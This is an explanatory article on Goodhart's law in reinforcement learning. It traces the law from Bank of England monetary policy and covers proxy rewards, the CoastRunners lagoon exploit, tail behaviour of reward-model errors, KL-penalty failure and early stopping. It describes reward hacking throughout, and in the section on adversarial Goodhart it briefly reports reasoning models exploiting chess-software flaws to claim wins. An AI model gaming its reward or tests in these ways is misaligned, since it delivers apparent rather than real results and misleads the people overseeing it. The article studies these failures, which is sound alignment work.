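# Goodhart's law in deep reinforcement learning: genuine rewards, exploitable proxies and training on above-average outcomes

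## What is Goodhart's law, and how does reinforcement learning turn a score into behaviour?

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to become a worse guide once people use it as a target. It began as a remark about monetary policy, and people now apply it to school examinations, hospital statistics, research rankings and computer programs that learn. Deep reinforcement learning is a way of training such programs in which a neural network tries actions, receives a numerical score, and is adjusted to score higher. The score usually stands in for something the designers want but cannot measure directly or easily. The method is unusually exposed to Goodhart's law because the training only works to raise the score.

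### From the Bank of England to the university audit

The law is named after Charles Goodhart, an economist who worked at the Bank of England from 1968 to 1985. According to his memoir, *Whither Now?* (1997), the Bank asked him around 1970 to find out whether Britain's demand for money, the amount that people and firms held, could be predicted from incomes and interest rates. The relationship looked stable both for narrow money (M1) and for a broader total, sterling M3, which also counted interest-bearing deposits. The Bank used the finding as one argument for scrapping its direct limits on bank lending, because if money holdings responded predictably to interest rates, then interest rates alone could control them. The limits ended in 1971. Over the next two years broad money grew far faster than incomes and interest rates could explain, and the equation linking them failed "within a couple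 of years of being estimated", as Goodhart put it.

Critics blamed lax monetary policy, but Goodhart thought the reform had changed how banks behaved. Once banks were free to compete, they offered much better rates on deposits, until some borrowers could arguably profit by taking out a loan and depositing the money. Broad money grew for reasons that had little to do with income, while the equation for M1 kept working. Goodhart also noticed that equations of this kind became less reliable in most developed countries in those years, and that the worst failure was almost always in the equation for whichever total the central bank had chosen as its preferred indicator.

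He turned that observation into a joke for a conference in Sydney in July 1975. The Reserve Bank of Australia, which published the proceedings, lists his paper as the first to mention "Goodhart's Law". Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, quote the original wording: "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". (By 1997 Goodhart remembered the line without the "tend to".)

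The version of Goodhart's law in general use today comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, according to the essay *A New Morality of Attainment (Goodhart’s Law)*. In 1997, writing about audit in British universities, she said, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Her example was the examination. The more everyone expects good results, the less the results show about the differences between students.

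Goodhart's sentence describes a relationship between two quantities that held before anyone tried to use it. Strathern's mentions only the measure, which makes it easier to remember but also easier to overstate. Both have exceptions. The economist Noah Smith, whom the same essay quotes, offers hand-washing as a counterexample. It was correlated with less disease before governments promoted it, and it still is. Presumably the correlation survives because washing hands prevents infection. Whether a measure remains useful as a target therefore depends a good deal on what else can raise it besides the thing people want.

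Manheim and Garrabrant say that a Goodhart effect occurs when optimisation destroys the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy. This definition suits machine learning better than either slogan. They add that the effect matters more as more optimising power is applied to the proxy, which is why they single out artificial intelligence. Reinforcement learning directly applies such power to a proxy.

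### The reinforcement learning loop

Suppose a program, the *agent*, is learning to play a boat-racing video game. At each moment the game is in some *state*, which includes the boats' positions and speeds and what lies ahead. The agent picks an *action*, such as steering left, and the game moves to a new state and produces a number, the *reward*. This repeats until the attempt, or *episode*, ends. The agent chooses its actions by a rule called its *policy*. A policy usually consists of probabilities, so in a given state the agent might steer left 70% of the time and right 30%. This randomness lets it discover things it has not tried before.

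The aim is to collect as much reward as possible over the whole episode. That total is the *return*. Most formulations discount later rewards a little, multiplying by a factor γ (gamma), between 0 and 1, for every step of delay:

return = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 on the third step is worth 8.1 at the start, while a reward of 2 on each of the three steps is worth 5.42. A policy can therefore gain by passing up mediocre rewards now for a high one later, as *Efficient Neural Clause-Selection Reinforcement* (2025) notes in its summary of the method.

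The standard mathematical model of this loop is the *Markov decision process*. It consists of a set of states, with probabilities for where an episode starts; a set of actions; a rule that gives the probability of each next state and reward for every state and action; and the discount factor. "Markov" refers to the assumption that what happens next depends only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there. *A Brief Survey of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017) calls this assumption somewhat unrealistic because it requires the agent to observe the full state. For example, a still picture of a boat race does not show how fast the boats are going. A common remedy is a network with memory.

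The role of the reward in this model matters most for Goodhart's law. The return depends only on a single reward function, and the model does not include the designers' reasons for choosing that function.

Training starts with a policy that acts more or less at random. *Neural and Tensor Networks in the Study of Quantum Annealing Processors* (2026) explains in an appendix that the agent has no labelled right answers to copy and has to discover by trial and error which actions bring the most reward in the long run. The agent plays a batch of episodes, and the training procedure then adjusts the policy so that actions followed by better-than-average reward become more likely and those followed by worse-than-average reward become less likely. An action's margin over the average is its *advantage*. The agent then plays another batch with the new policy, and the process repeats. The average rises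 as the policy improves, so an action good enough to be reinforced early in training may be below average later.

The "deep" in deep reinforcement learning refers to deep neural networks, which here play the part of the policy. *Contextual Decision Trees* (2022) describes a usual arrangement. The network takes in the state and puts out a probability for each action. How it does so depends on a long list of adjustable numbers, its parameters θ, and each update moves them a small step in the direction that raises the expected return J:

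θ_new = θ_old + α∇J(θ_old)

The gradient ∇J is the direction of steepest increase, and α, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. Older work mostly used linear functions, which are weighted sums, because these came with guarantees that learning would converge, according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018). Neural networks generally lack such guarantees, but they can represent far more complicated behaviour and work from raw input such as the pixels on a screen. Because they can represent more behaviours, they can also represent more ways of scoring, including some that the designers never imagined.

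### The CoastRunners boat race

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild*, written by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei in December 2016, describes the best-known example, an agent trained to play a boat-racing game called CoastRunners. Most people would say that the point of the game is to finish the race quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. However, the game gives players points for hitting targets along the route and does not directly reward progress round the course. OpenAI assumed that the score would reflect how well the agent raced, and included the game in an internal benchmark of reinforcement learning systems on racing games.

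The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could steer in a large circle and repeatedly knock over the same three targets, timing its movements to reach them just as they reappeared. It kept catching fire, hitting other boats and going the wrong way along the track. Yet without needing to finish the race, it scored on average 20 percent more than human players, and more than anyone could score by completing the course in the normal way.

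This can happen even when the training procedure works correctly. Suppose, using invented figures, that a normal run round the course brings 1,000 points and that circling the lagoon for the same length of time brings 1,200. Early in training the boat moves erratically, and a few episodes happen to include a turn through the lagoon and some hits. Those episodes score above average, so the steering that led there becomes more likely. Later episodes spend longer in the lagoon, well-timed circles score more than badly timed ones, and the score climbs towards 1,200. A fire or a collision matters only if it reduces the score, and whether the boat finishes the race is not part of the calculation. OpenAI suggested that an agent trained to imitate human players would have gone round the course, because the vast majority of people would try to.

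The *true reward* measures what the designers actually want, whether or not anyone can compute it. In CoastRunners, that means finishing fast and ahead of the field. The *proxy reward* is the score that the policy trains on instead, here the game's points. An *exploitable point* is a behaviour that scores high on the proxy reward and low on the true reward, like circling in the lagoon. ("Point" here means a place in the space of possible behaviours, not a point in the game.) Researchers call it *reward hacking* when a policy raises its proxy reward but its true reward falls or doesn't rise with it.

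An imperfect proxy can be safe if its error is small for every behaviour. Suppose the proxy and the true reward use the same scale and never differ by more than some small amount ε. Then the behaviour with the highest proxy reward has a true reward within 2ε of the best achievable, because at worst the proxy overrates that behaviour by ε and underrates the truly best one by ε. A proxy can therefore be badly exploited only if it has a large error somewhere. The CoastRunners score may have tracked racing performance fairly well for boats that went round the course, as OpenAI intended, but it did not track it at all in the lagoon. Checking a proxy against ordinary behaviour gives little protection against such errors, because training moves the policy towards wherever the proxy is highest, which may be far from ordinary behaviour.

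According to OpenAI, designers use imperfect but easily measured proxies because capturing exactly what they want is often difficult or infeasible, and this often works well. Such proxies are common throughout current AI. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives user ratings as a proxy for helpful conversation, benchmark scores as a proxy for competence, and unit tests, which are small automatic checks on a program, as a proxy for working code. Similar problems can arise without reinforcement learning. Rogero cites a 2018 study by Zech and colleagues of networks that learned to detect pneumonia from labelled chest scans. The networks picked up on which hospital a scan came from, since some hospitals had more pneumonia than others, and they did much worse on unfamiliar scans. In reinforcement learning, the agent also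 produces its own data, so a policy that has begun to circle in the lagoon spends more of its next batch of episodes there and gets more practice at circling.

### Rewards at the end and rewards along the way

An alternative would have been to reward the boat only for finishing. This is a *terminal reward*, given once, at the end of an attempt, for the final result. But a boat steering at random may hardly ever finish, and if nearly every episode ends without a reward, there is almost never a better-than-average episode to reinforce.

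Designers therefore often use *milestone rewards*, which they give during an attempt for intermediate steps that they think lead to the goal. The usual name for this is reward shaping. DeepMind (2020) says it can make some objectives easier to learn, but warns that it can also change which policy is best. Its example is the same boat, and it describes the targets as a shaping reward given to the agent. In OpenAI's first-hand account, the game itself awarded points for hitting them. Either way, the targets work as milestones, since they lie along the route. The game gave no separate reward for progress round the course.

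Language models fit into the same loop. The policy is the model, the state is the prompt plus whatever text the model has written so far, and the action is the next word or piece of a word. In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, or RLVR, developers train the model with rewards from an automatic *verifier* that checks its responses. A verifier might compare the final answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution, or run a piece of code against a set of tests. The model typically receives a single terminal reward for the finished response.

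The word "terminal" has two senses. In reinforcement learning it refers to timing. An episode stops at a terminal state, and a terminal reward arrives when the attempt is over. Philosophers, and many people who write about AI safety, also call a goal or value "terminal" when someone wants it for itself and not as a means to something else. From here on, "terminal" always refers to timing, and a thing wanted for itself is an *end goal*. A terminal reward can be given for something that isn't an end goal. For example, a verifier might reward a model once, at the end, for code that passes its tests, but hardly anyone wants passed tests for their own sake. Developers want software that works, and they use the tests as evidence that it does.

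## Why does choosing the highest scores also choose the errors in the score?

A proxy reward equals the true reward plus an error, which is positive when the proxy is too high and negative when it is too low. A behaviour can score high because it is good, because its error is positive, or both. Choosing the highest of many scores therefore selects partly for positive errors, even if the errors average zero over all behaviours. How much of a top score is error depends on how common large errors are compared with large true rewards, and on which behaviours have the large errors.

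### Four mechanisms

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four ways that optimising a proxy can break its connection with the goal, and note that these often occur together.

*Regressional* Goodhart is the purely statistical case, in which the proxy is the goal plus noise. Suppose a language model writes many answers to a question, and a reward model (a network that predicts which answers people will prefer) scores them with some random error. The top-scoring answer is probably better than average, but random error probably also raised its score. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this effect unavoidable with any inexact measure.

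In *extremal* Goodhart, optimisation reaches situations unlike those in which people observed the relationship. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes how this happens in reinforcement learning. Early on, a high proxy reward goes with real quality, but strong optimisation then pushes the policy towards outputs that the evaluator's training data barely covered. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a numerical example in which a model produces outputs A and B 49% of the time each and output C 2% of the time. Their true qualities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and their proxy rewards are 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. Because C is rare, proxy and quality are positively correlated over the model's ordinary output. But a policy that fully maximises the proxy produces only C, and its average quality drops from 0.74 to 0.4. The CoastRunners lagoon was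 a similar case.

*Causal* Goodhart occurs when someone raises the proxy by changing something that correlates with the goal but doesn't cause it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives answer length as an example. Informative answers tend to be longer, so a reward model may learn to favour length, and optimising for its score then produces longer answers that are no better. *Better Call Reward* (2026) trained a legal reasoning model on a reward for surface features of legal writing, such as citations and legalese. Over about 15,000 reward calls, the proxy reward rose from −0.5 to +1.7, while the true reward stayed near zero.

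*Adversarial* Goodhart involves another agent with goals of its own. The traditional example is a bounty on dead cobras in colonial India, which supposedly led people to breed cobras. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) cites a modern example, in which researchers told reasoning models to beat a chess engine. Once legal play looked hopeless, the models often exploited flaws in the game's software to register a win. This is adversarial only if one credits the models with a goal of their own. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* left out adversarial effects because the models of 2022 were too weak to produce them, but warned that later models might be capable of them.

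### The best of a thousand samples

The regressional case is simple enough to work out exactly. Let the true values of a policy's outputs follow a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Let the errors follow the same distribution, independently of the true values:

proxy = true value + error

The variances of the true value and the error add up to 2, so the proxy has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. Suppose we draw 1,000 outputs and keep the one with the highest proxy score, which is called best-of-n sampling. The largest of 1,000 standard normal draws averages 3.24, so the selected output's expected proxy score is √2 × 3.24, or about 4.58. The proxy is the sum of the true value and the error, which have the same distribution, so on average each contributes half of that score, about 2.29.

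| Samples | Expected top score | True value of the winner | Error of the winner | Best true value in the batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 2.29 | 3.24 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.88 | 3.44 | 3.44 | 4.86 |

The score is twice the winner's true value, and the gap between them grows with the number of samples, but the true value grows too. With normal distributions, the share of a high score that is real equals the variance of the true values divided by the variance of the proxy. If the errors had a standard deviation of 2 instead of 1, only a fifth of the top score would be real. The best of 1,000 would then score 7.25 and have a true value of 1.45, still well above the average output's true value of zero.

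Decision analysts know this overstatement as the *optimizer's curse*, the name that Smith and Winkler (2006) gave it in *The Optimizer's Curse*. They showed that someone who picks the option with the highest estimated value should expect disappointment, even if every single estimate is unbiased. Take three options that are all truly worth zero, with estimates that have a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85, and all of that is error. The disappointment shrinks when the options really differ, because the winner then more often wins on merit. It is 0.54 when the true values lie one unit apart, and 0.07 when they lie three units apart. (The original article had 0.22 for the one-unit case; Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"*, traced the mistake to their simulation.)

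Their Bayesian remedy is to pull each estimate towards the average by an amount that depends on how noisy it is. In the worked example, this means halving every score. For this reason, *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls regressional Goodhart the easiest form to beat. However, halving every score leaves the same output on top, so the correction removes the disappointment without improving the choice. It changes the choice only when some scores are noisier than others. Suppose one output scores 4 with an error variance of 3, and another scores 2 with an error variance of 0.25. If the true values are standard normal, the corrected scores are 1 and 1.6, so the second output is chosen. Designers can make this correction only if they know how the errors behave, and they often don't.

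### When large errors are more common than large true values

The even split between truth and error depends on the normal distribution, whose tails thin out very fast. Two fairly large values are therefore much more likely than one extreme value with the same sum. For example, if true values and errors are both standard normal and an output scores 10, a true value of 5 with an error of 5 is about 70 billion times more likely than a true value of 0 with an error of 10.

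If the true values are still normal but the density of the errors falls off like 1/x⁴ for large x, an error of 10 is merely uncommon. A true value of 0 with an error of 10 is then about 17,000 times likelier than a true value of 5 with an error of 5. For a large score m, the expected true value is roughly 4/m, or 0.4 for a score of 10 and 0.04 for a score of 100. The top scores are therefore almost all error, and beyond a certain point the expected true value falls as the score rises.

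A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x, and *light-tailed* otherwise. Power laws such as 1/x⁴ are heavy-tailed, and the normal distribution is light-tailed. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proved a general version of the example. If the error is independent of the true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, then the average true value of the outputs above a threshold falls back to the overall average as the threshold rises, so extreme selection ends up no better than picking at random.

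El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call Goodhart's law *weak* when further optimisation is useless and *strong* when it does harm. They select the options with the highest measured scores and examine how the measure correlates with the goal among them as the selected fraction shrinks. When the goal is spread evenly between 0 and 1, an exponentially distributed error gives the weak law, because past some threshold the correlation is exactly zero and the goal stops improving. A power-law error gives the strong law. The correlation turns negative, and the average value of the goal first rises and then falls back to what it was without selection, so the harm is relative to stopping earlier, not to making no selection.

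The negative correlation arises because, when errors follow a power law, options that need a larger error to pass a threshold typically exceed it by more if they pass. Bad options need larger errors than good ones, so the worst options that pass tend to do so by the widest margin.

For errors of this kind, El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest a limit on selection. If ρ is the overall correlation between measure and goal, keeping a smaller fraction than √(1/ρ² − 1) may be counterproductive. A correlation of 0.9 then allows keeping roughly the top half, 0.99 allows the top 14%, and keeping the top 1% requires 0.99995. This limit is far too strict for light tails. In the normal example above, the correlation is only 0.71, so the formula would rule out any selection, although choosing one output in a thousand helped a lot.

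They also simulated a recommendation algorithm whose designers underestimate how addictive its content is. Measured and real user satisfaction had a correlation of 0.8 across 100,000 settings of the algorithm. The setting with the highest measured satisfaction, 61,099, had a real satisfaction of 986, while the highest real satisfaction available was 56,539.

*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) derives the corresponding results for best-of-n sampling when the true reward has a ceiling. As n grows, the true reward of the winner approaches the ceiling under normal errors, levels off under errors with exponential tails, and returns to the average under heavy-tailed errors. In simulations with up to 512 samples, the heaviest-tailed errors produced a downturn at every level of correlation tested. A much milder heavy tail produced no downturn in that range, but the theory implies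 that one must come eventually, so a true reward that is still rising at 512 samples may be falling by 5,000.

### Why a KL penalty can fail

Developers who train language models on a learned reward usually try to limit such damage by keeping the policy close to where it started. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), they fit a reward model to people's judgements of responses and then train the language model to maximise

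expected proxy reward − β × KL divergence

The KL divergence measures how far the policy's output probabilities have moved from those of the starting policy. If an output x had probability Q(x) before training and has P(x) now, then

KL = Σ P(x) log(P(x)/Q(x))

The number β sets the weight of the penalty. The idea is that the reward model is fairly accurate for outputs like those it learned from, so a policy that produces similar outputs cannot exploit it much.

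Kwa and colleagues proved that this reasoning fails if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the starting policy. For any average score, however high, and any limit on KL divergence from the starting policy, however small, there is a policy that achieves the score within the limit. Their proof constructs one by leaving the starting policy almost unchanged, except that the probability of scoring above some large t rises from p to c/t. This raises the average score by about c or more. The KL divergence is at most (c/t) × log(1/p). With a heavy tail, log(1/p) grows more slowly than t, so the divergence shrinks towards zero as t increases.

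Suppose that p = 1/t³ and c = 10. With t = 1,000, the new policy produces extreme outputs 1% of the time, and its KL divergence from the original policy is about 0.15. With t = 1,000,000, it produces them once in 100,000 outputs, the average score still rises by at least 10, and the KL divergence is about 0.0003. If the scores were normal with a standard deviation of 1, raising the average by 10 would require a KL divergence of at least 50. The heavy-tailed policy behaves just as before in nearly all its outputs, so if true values are light-tailed, its true reward stays about the same even as the proxy reward grows without limit. The paper's title calls this outcome "catastrophic Goodhart".

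If the error and the true value are independent and light-tailed, and the true value has no upper bound, the true reward of the best policy rises without limit as β approaches zero.

The theorem about heavy tails shows that bad policies exist, but not that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues think ordinary training is more likely to raise both the proxy reward and the KL divergence, which may let the true reward rise too. They worry more about training that holds the KL divergence at a fixed value. Once the proxy reward is large, it rises most when the policy's rare exploits become more extreme, and the rest of the policy's behavior can get worse to keep the KL divergence fixed. Capping the reward prevents the catastrophe, but it can cause harm if the real stakes are heavy-tailed. For example, a stock-trading agent with clipped rewards would have no incentive to avoid huge losses.

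Penalising the Rényi divergence instead of the KL divergence also helps. It averages a power of the ratio P/Q instead of its logarithm, so it heavily penalises multiplying the probability of a rare output by a billion. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) show in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* that, for a broad family of heavy tails, capping the Rényi divergence limits how far the proxy reward can rise. They also find best-of-n sampling less exposed than KL-penalised training, because the top score among n samples grows only as a power of log n for those tails. However, limiting the rise of the proxy reward does not by itself increase the true reward.

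Kwa and colleagues tested whether two open reward models, one built on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha, have heavy-tailed scores. They scored 30,000 strings of random tokens, and they had Starling score 16,000 texts written by the chatbot Llama 7B-chat. Starling's scores on the chatbot's texts looked roughly normal, but its scores on the random strings didn't clearly show whether the tail was heavy. The researchers then used a search algorithm to find high-scoring strings. The best one scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33, but the chatbot would almost never have written it. A policy that used this string 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 but raise the average score by only about 0.02.

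This is decent evidence that those two models were safe from the catastrophe. However, the search covered a tiny part of the possible strings, and light-tailed scores only suggest light-tailed errors. Zhang and colleagues agree that widely used open reward models often look light-tailed on familiar kinds of prompt. To test their penalty, they had to create heavy tails artificially by raising the size of each reward to the sixth, eighth or tenth power.

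### Errors that depend on the true value

If real reward models have light tails, the theory for independent errors implies that optimising them should keep improving true performance. But other researchers have measured true performance falling under optimisation against learned reward models. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the independence assumption is wrong and that outputs with large errors may also be worse.

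A difference in spread is enough to cause this. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) considers questions with right and wrong answers, where both kinds receive normally distributed scores. Right answers have the higher mean, but the scores of wrong answers vary more. Write μ for a mean and σ for a standard deviation, with c for correct and w for wrong. The highest of n scores lies near μ + σ√(2 log n), so the wrong answers' larger σ counts for more as n grows. The best wrong answer catches up with the best right one at about

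n* = exp((μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²))

If the means are 1 apart, this gives about 3,000 samples when the standard deviations are 1 and 1.25, but only 7 when they are 1 and 1.5. Gui and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for graded rewards. If the error is normally distributed but largest for bad outputs, the highest-scoring output can be worse than a random pick once enough samples are drawn.

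Nor does it help for the proxy to be right on average at every level of quality. Kwa and colleagues give a counterexample in which true values are standard normal and the proxy is exact except for true values between −1 and 1, where it has a normal error with mean zero and standard deviation 2. A very high score then nearly always comes from a middling output with a large error, since truly exceptional outputs are much rarer. However strict the selection, the winner's true value doesn't climb past 1. (They put the limit at 0, but the calculation gives 1, the upper edge of the noisy band.)

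Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the independence assumption and add a third category. Goodhart's law is *benign* when measure and goal stop correlating among the top scores but the goal still rises towards its maximum. They prove that this happens when error and goal are jointly normal and the goal has the larger variance, whatever their correlation. Goodhart's law is also benign in the thousand samples above.

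They also use "strong" to mean that optimisation drives the goal to its minimum, which is worse than El-Mhamdi and Hoang's version. In their example the goal is always positive, the error is heavy-tailed, and large errors occur mainly where the goal is close to zero. Selecting for high scores then selects for large errors, and so for a goal near zero. Surprisingly, the goal falls faster when the error has a lighter tail. Predicting how bad the outcome will be therefore requires knowing which behaviours have the large errors, as well as how heavy the tail is.

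### When the top score is a good choice

Dependence between the error and the true value can also help. If the error in the thousand-sample example has a covariance of 0.5 with the true value, the proxy tends to exaggerate real differences, and the winner's expected true value rises from 2.29 to 2.81. With a covariance of −0.5, it falls to 1.62. Someone who keeps the best of a fixed number of samples will therefore usually want an error that is positively correlated with the goal. A summary table in Majka and El-Mhamdi instead compares outputs above the same score, which is why negative covariance appears to help the goal there.

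Stricter selection can also make the measure more reliable when the goal is heavy-tailed. El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that if the goal and the error both follow power laws and the goal has the heavier tail, the correlation between the measure and the goal among the top scores approaches 1 as selection becomes stricter.

Even a badly flawed proxy can be useful if the selection is weak. Take the three outputs A, B and C again, where C scores highest on the proxy but is rare and bad. A single sample has an average quality of 0.74. The best of four by proxy score averages 0.84, because C is seldom in the batch and A usually beats B. The best of 100 averages 0.47, because C is nearly always in the batch. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves a related result, which it calls Goldilocks' law. However little information a proxy can carry about the true reward, some proxy within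 that limit still improves on the status quo if the optimisation is limited enough.

It is hard to know when to stop optimising. Maier and colleagues argue that nobody can find the breaking point in advance, because the tail of the error depends on a true goal that nobody can write down. They conclude that the strong law is a plausible default for general-purpose AI and that developers need a principled limit on optimisation. They are right that the tail is hard to see, since Gui and colleagues prove that a defect affecting only the top-scoring one in a thousand outputs has little effect until someone draws about a thousand samples. But the tail may not be heavy, and Gui and colleagues found few failures in practice. They checked 65 pairings of a reward model with a task, and the top eighth of responses by score was worse than average in only six, all of which involved writing code. However,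 they used only 32 responses per prompt, and reinforcement learning can push a policy much further than choosing the best of 32.

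## Why can true performance fall while the reward keeps rising?

Training a policy differs from picking the best of a batch because each update starts from the policy that the previous update produced. In many experiments, the true reward rises with the proxy reward at first, then peaks and falls while the proxy reward keeps rising. Heavy-tailed errors are one possible cause. Another is a limit on what a policy can do, which does not depend on chance.

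### Return as a linear function

An *occupancy measure* records how often a policy takes each action in each state, counting later steps for less:

η(s, a) = Σ γᵗ × P(the agent is in state s and takes action a at step t)

Every time the agent takes action a in state s, it earns the reward R(s, a). The expected return is therefore a weighted sum:

J = Σ η(s, a) × R(s, a)

This makes the return linear in the occupancy measure. If one policy's occupancy measure lies halfway between those of two others, its return is the average of theirs. Averaging two policies' action probabilities does not generally average their returns. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe et al., 2022) gives the example of a hallway in which an agent can go left or right. If the agent tosses one coin at the start and sticks with the result, its occupancy measure is the average of those for "always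 left" and "always right". If it tosses a coin at every step, its action probabilities are the average of the two policies', but it wanders around the middle of the hallway and its occupancy measure is quite different.

With a finite number of states and actions, the occupancy measures of all possible policies form a *polytope*, a solid with flat faces and sharp corners, usually in many dimensions. The corners correspond to deterministic policies, which always take the same action in a given state. Two states with two actions each give a flat polygon with at most four corners, and three such states give a three-dimensional solid with at most eight. Since the return is linear in the occupancy measure, at least one corner always has the highest return. Training moves the policy through the polytope in a direction that increases the proxy reward, which usually differs from the direction that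 increases the true reward fastest.

### Almost every proxy is hackable

Skalse and colleagues call a proxy *hackable* if switching from one policy to another can raise the expected proxy return while lowering the expected true return. Otherwise the proxy is *unhackable*, and a policy change that raises the expected proxy return never lowers the expected true return.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each truly worth 1. Suppose the proxy gives 1 for the attic, 1 for the bedroom and 0 for the kitchen. If the robot makes a definite choice of rooms, this proxy is unhackable, because raising it means cleaning at least one more rewarded room and giving up at most the kitchen, so the true reward can't fall. But if the proxy rewards only the attic, the robot can switch from cleaning the bedroom and kitchen to cleaning the attic, which raises the proxy from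 0 to 1 and lowers the true reward from 2 to 1. A proxy that ignores differences in value can also be safe or unsafe. Giving 1 for every room is unhackable if the attic, bedroom and kitchen are truly worth 1, 1.5 and 2. It is hackable if the kitchen is worth 3, because cleaning the attic and bedroom then scores higher than cleaning the kitchen but is worth less.

The safe cases are no longer safe once the robot can act at random. Suppose the proxy rewards cleaning the attic and bedroom. A robot that always cleans the kitchen, and cleans the attic half the time, has a proxy return of 0.5 and a true return of 1.5. A robot that cleans only the attic, and does so 60% of the time, has a return of 0.6 on both. Switching from the first policy to the second raises the proxy return but cuts the true return by more than half.

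Skalse and colleagues prove that if all stochastic policies are allowed, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is the same for every policy. Both rewards are linear functions on the polytope, and inside it a policy can change in any direction. If the two rewards increase in different directions, some changes therefore raise the proxy and lower the true reward. The same is true if only policies that are close to optimal on the proxy, or close to deterministic, are allowed, because those sets also leave room to move in every direction. For a finite set of policies, useful unhackable proxies always exist, but the policies that a neural network can represent vary continuously.

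*Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls this definition clearly too restrictive and proposes one based on correlation instead. Nearly every proxy fails the definition, so it can't be used to tell good proxies from bad ones. Skalse and colleagues accept that their definition may be too strict, and say that a hackable proxy is "far from a guarantee of hacking". Part of the problem is that the definition treats harmless and harmful disagreements alike. For example, a dishwashing robot's proxy would give a low reward for solving climate change, but the robot is very unlikely to come across that behaviour while learning to wash dishes. The theorem does show that no proxy that leaves something out is safe however training proceeds, but whether a given proxy does harm depends on the path that training takes.

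### The turn at the boundary

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains how training on a proxy can lead to a fall in the true return. It models training as steepest ascent, in which the policy always moves through the polytope in the direction that raises the proxy return fastest. It measures the distance between the proxy and the true reward as the angle between the directions in which their returns rise fastest. At 0 degrees, the two rewards rank all policies the same way. At any angle below 90 degrees, a step in the proxy's steepest direction also raises the true return, so training that starts in the interior begins by improving both.

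As training raises the proxy reward, the policy eventually reaches a boundary where the probability of some action is zero and can't fall further. The policy can't continue in the same direction, so it moves along the boundary in whichever direction still raises the proxy, even though this may lower the true reward.

A simplified version of the boat race, with invented figures, shows the whole sequence. Suppose the agent makes a single choice between racing, circling in the lagoon and drifting. The proxy pays 10 for racing, 12 for circling and 0 for drifting, while their true values are 10, 4 and 0. A policy consists of three probabilities that add up to 1, so the polytope is a triangle. Within it, the angle between the two rewards is about 46 degrees. Steepest ascent from an even split goes as follows:

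| Point on the path | Racing | Circling | Drifting | Proxy return | True return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 33% | 33% | 33% | 7.3 | 4.7 |
| Boundary | 45% | 55% | 0% | 11.1 | 6.7 |
| End | 0% | 100% | 0% | 12.0 | 4.0 |

At first, the policy raises the proxy return fastest by drifting less and both racing and circling more, which also raises the true return. Once the boat no longer drifts, the policy can raise the proxy return further only by replacing racing with circling. Each percentage point moved from racing to circling adds 0.02 to the proxy return and subtracts 0.06 from the true return. By the end, the policy has a lower true return than the one that acted at random.

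A turn can lower the true reward only if the angle between the two rewards is larger than the angle between the proxy and the line perpendicular to the face, so proxies close to the true reward are safer. In a larger problem, the path meets many faces and turns at each one. Karwowski and colleagues also prove that the proxy gained per unit of distance never increases along the path. Later stretches therefore point further away from the direction in which the proxy rises fastest, which makes them more likely to lower the true reward. This would explain why falls tend to come late in training, after a period when everything seemed to work.

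"Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning" tests how common the effect is in small artificial environments, including grids, cliff walks, branching trees and random transitions between states. For each environment, the paper draws two random rewards, treats one as the true reward, and blends in increasing amounts of the other to make ten proxies at different distances from it. It then computes policies under increasing optimisation pressure. In 19.3% of 30,400 cases, the true reward rose and then fell. Small falls were more common than large ones, and falls tended to be larger when the proxy was further from the true reward. The number of states made no significant difference. The effect can therefore occur without special construction, but 19.3% isn't an estimate for real systems, since designers' mistakes are not random blends.

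### Stopping early, and what it costs

The geometry also suggests when to stop. Suppose the designers don't know the true reward but are confident that its angle to the proxy is at most θ. Karwowski and colleagues stop training at the first point where the next step would satisfy

(gain in proxy return) / (distance moved) < sin θ × (steepness of the proxy)

where the steepness is the gain per unit of distance when nothing blocks the way. When the inequality holds, the next step is so nearly sideways that at least one possible true reward within the angle θ would fall. In the boat example, the proxy rises by 9.1 per unit of distance on the way to the boundary and by 1.4 after the turn. With θ = 46 degrees, the threshold is about 6.5, so training stops at the boundary, where the true return is highest.

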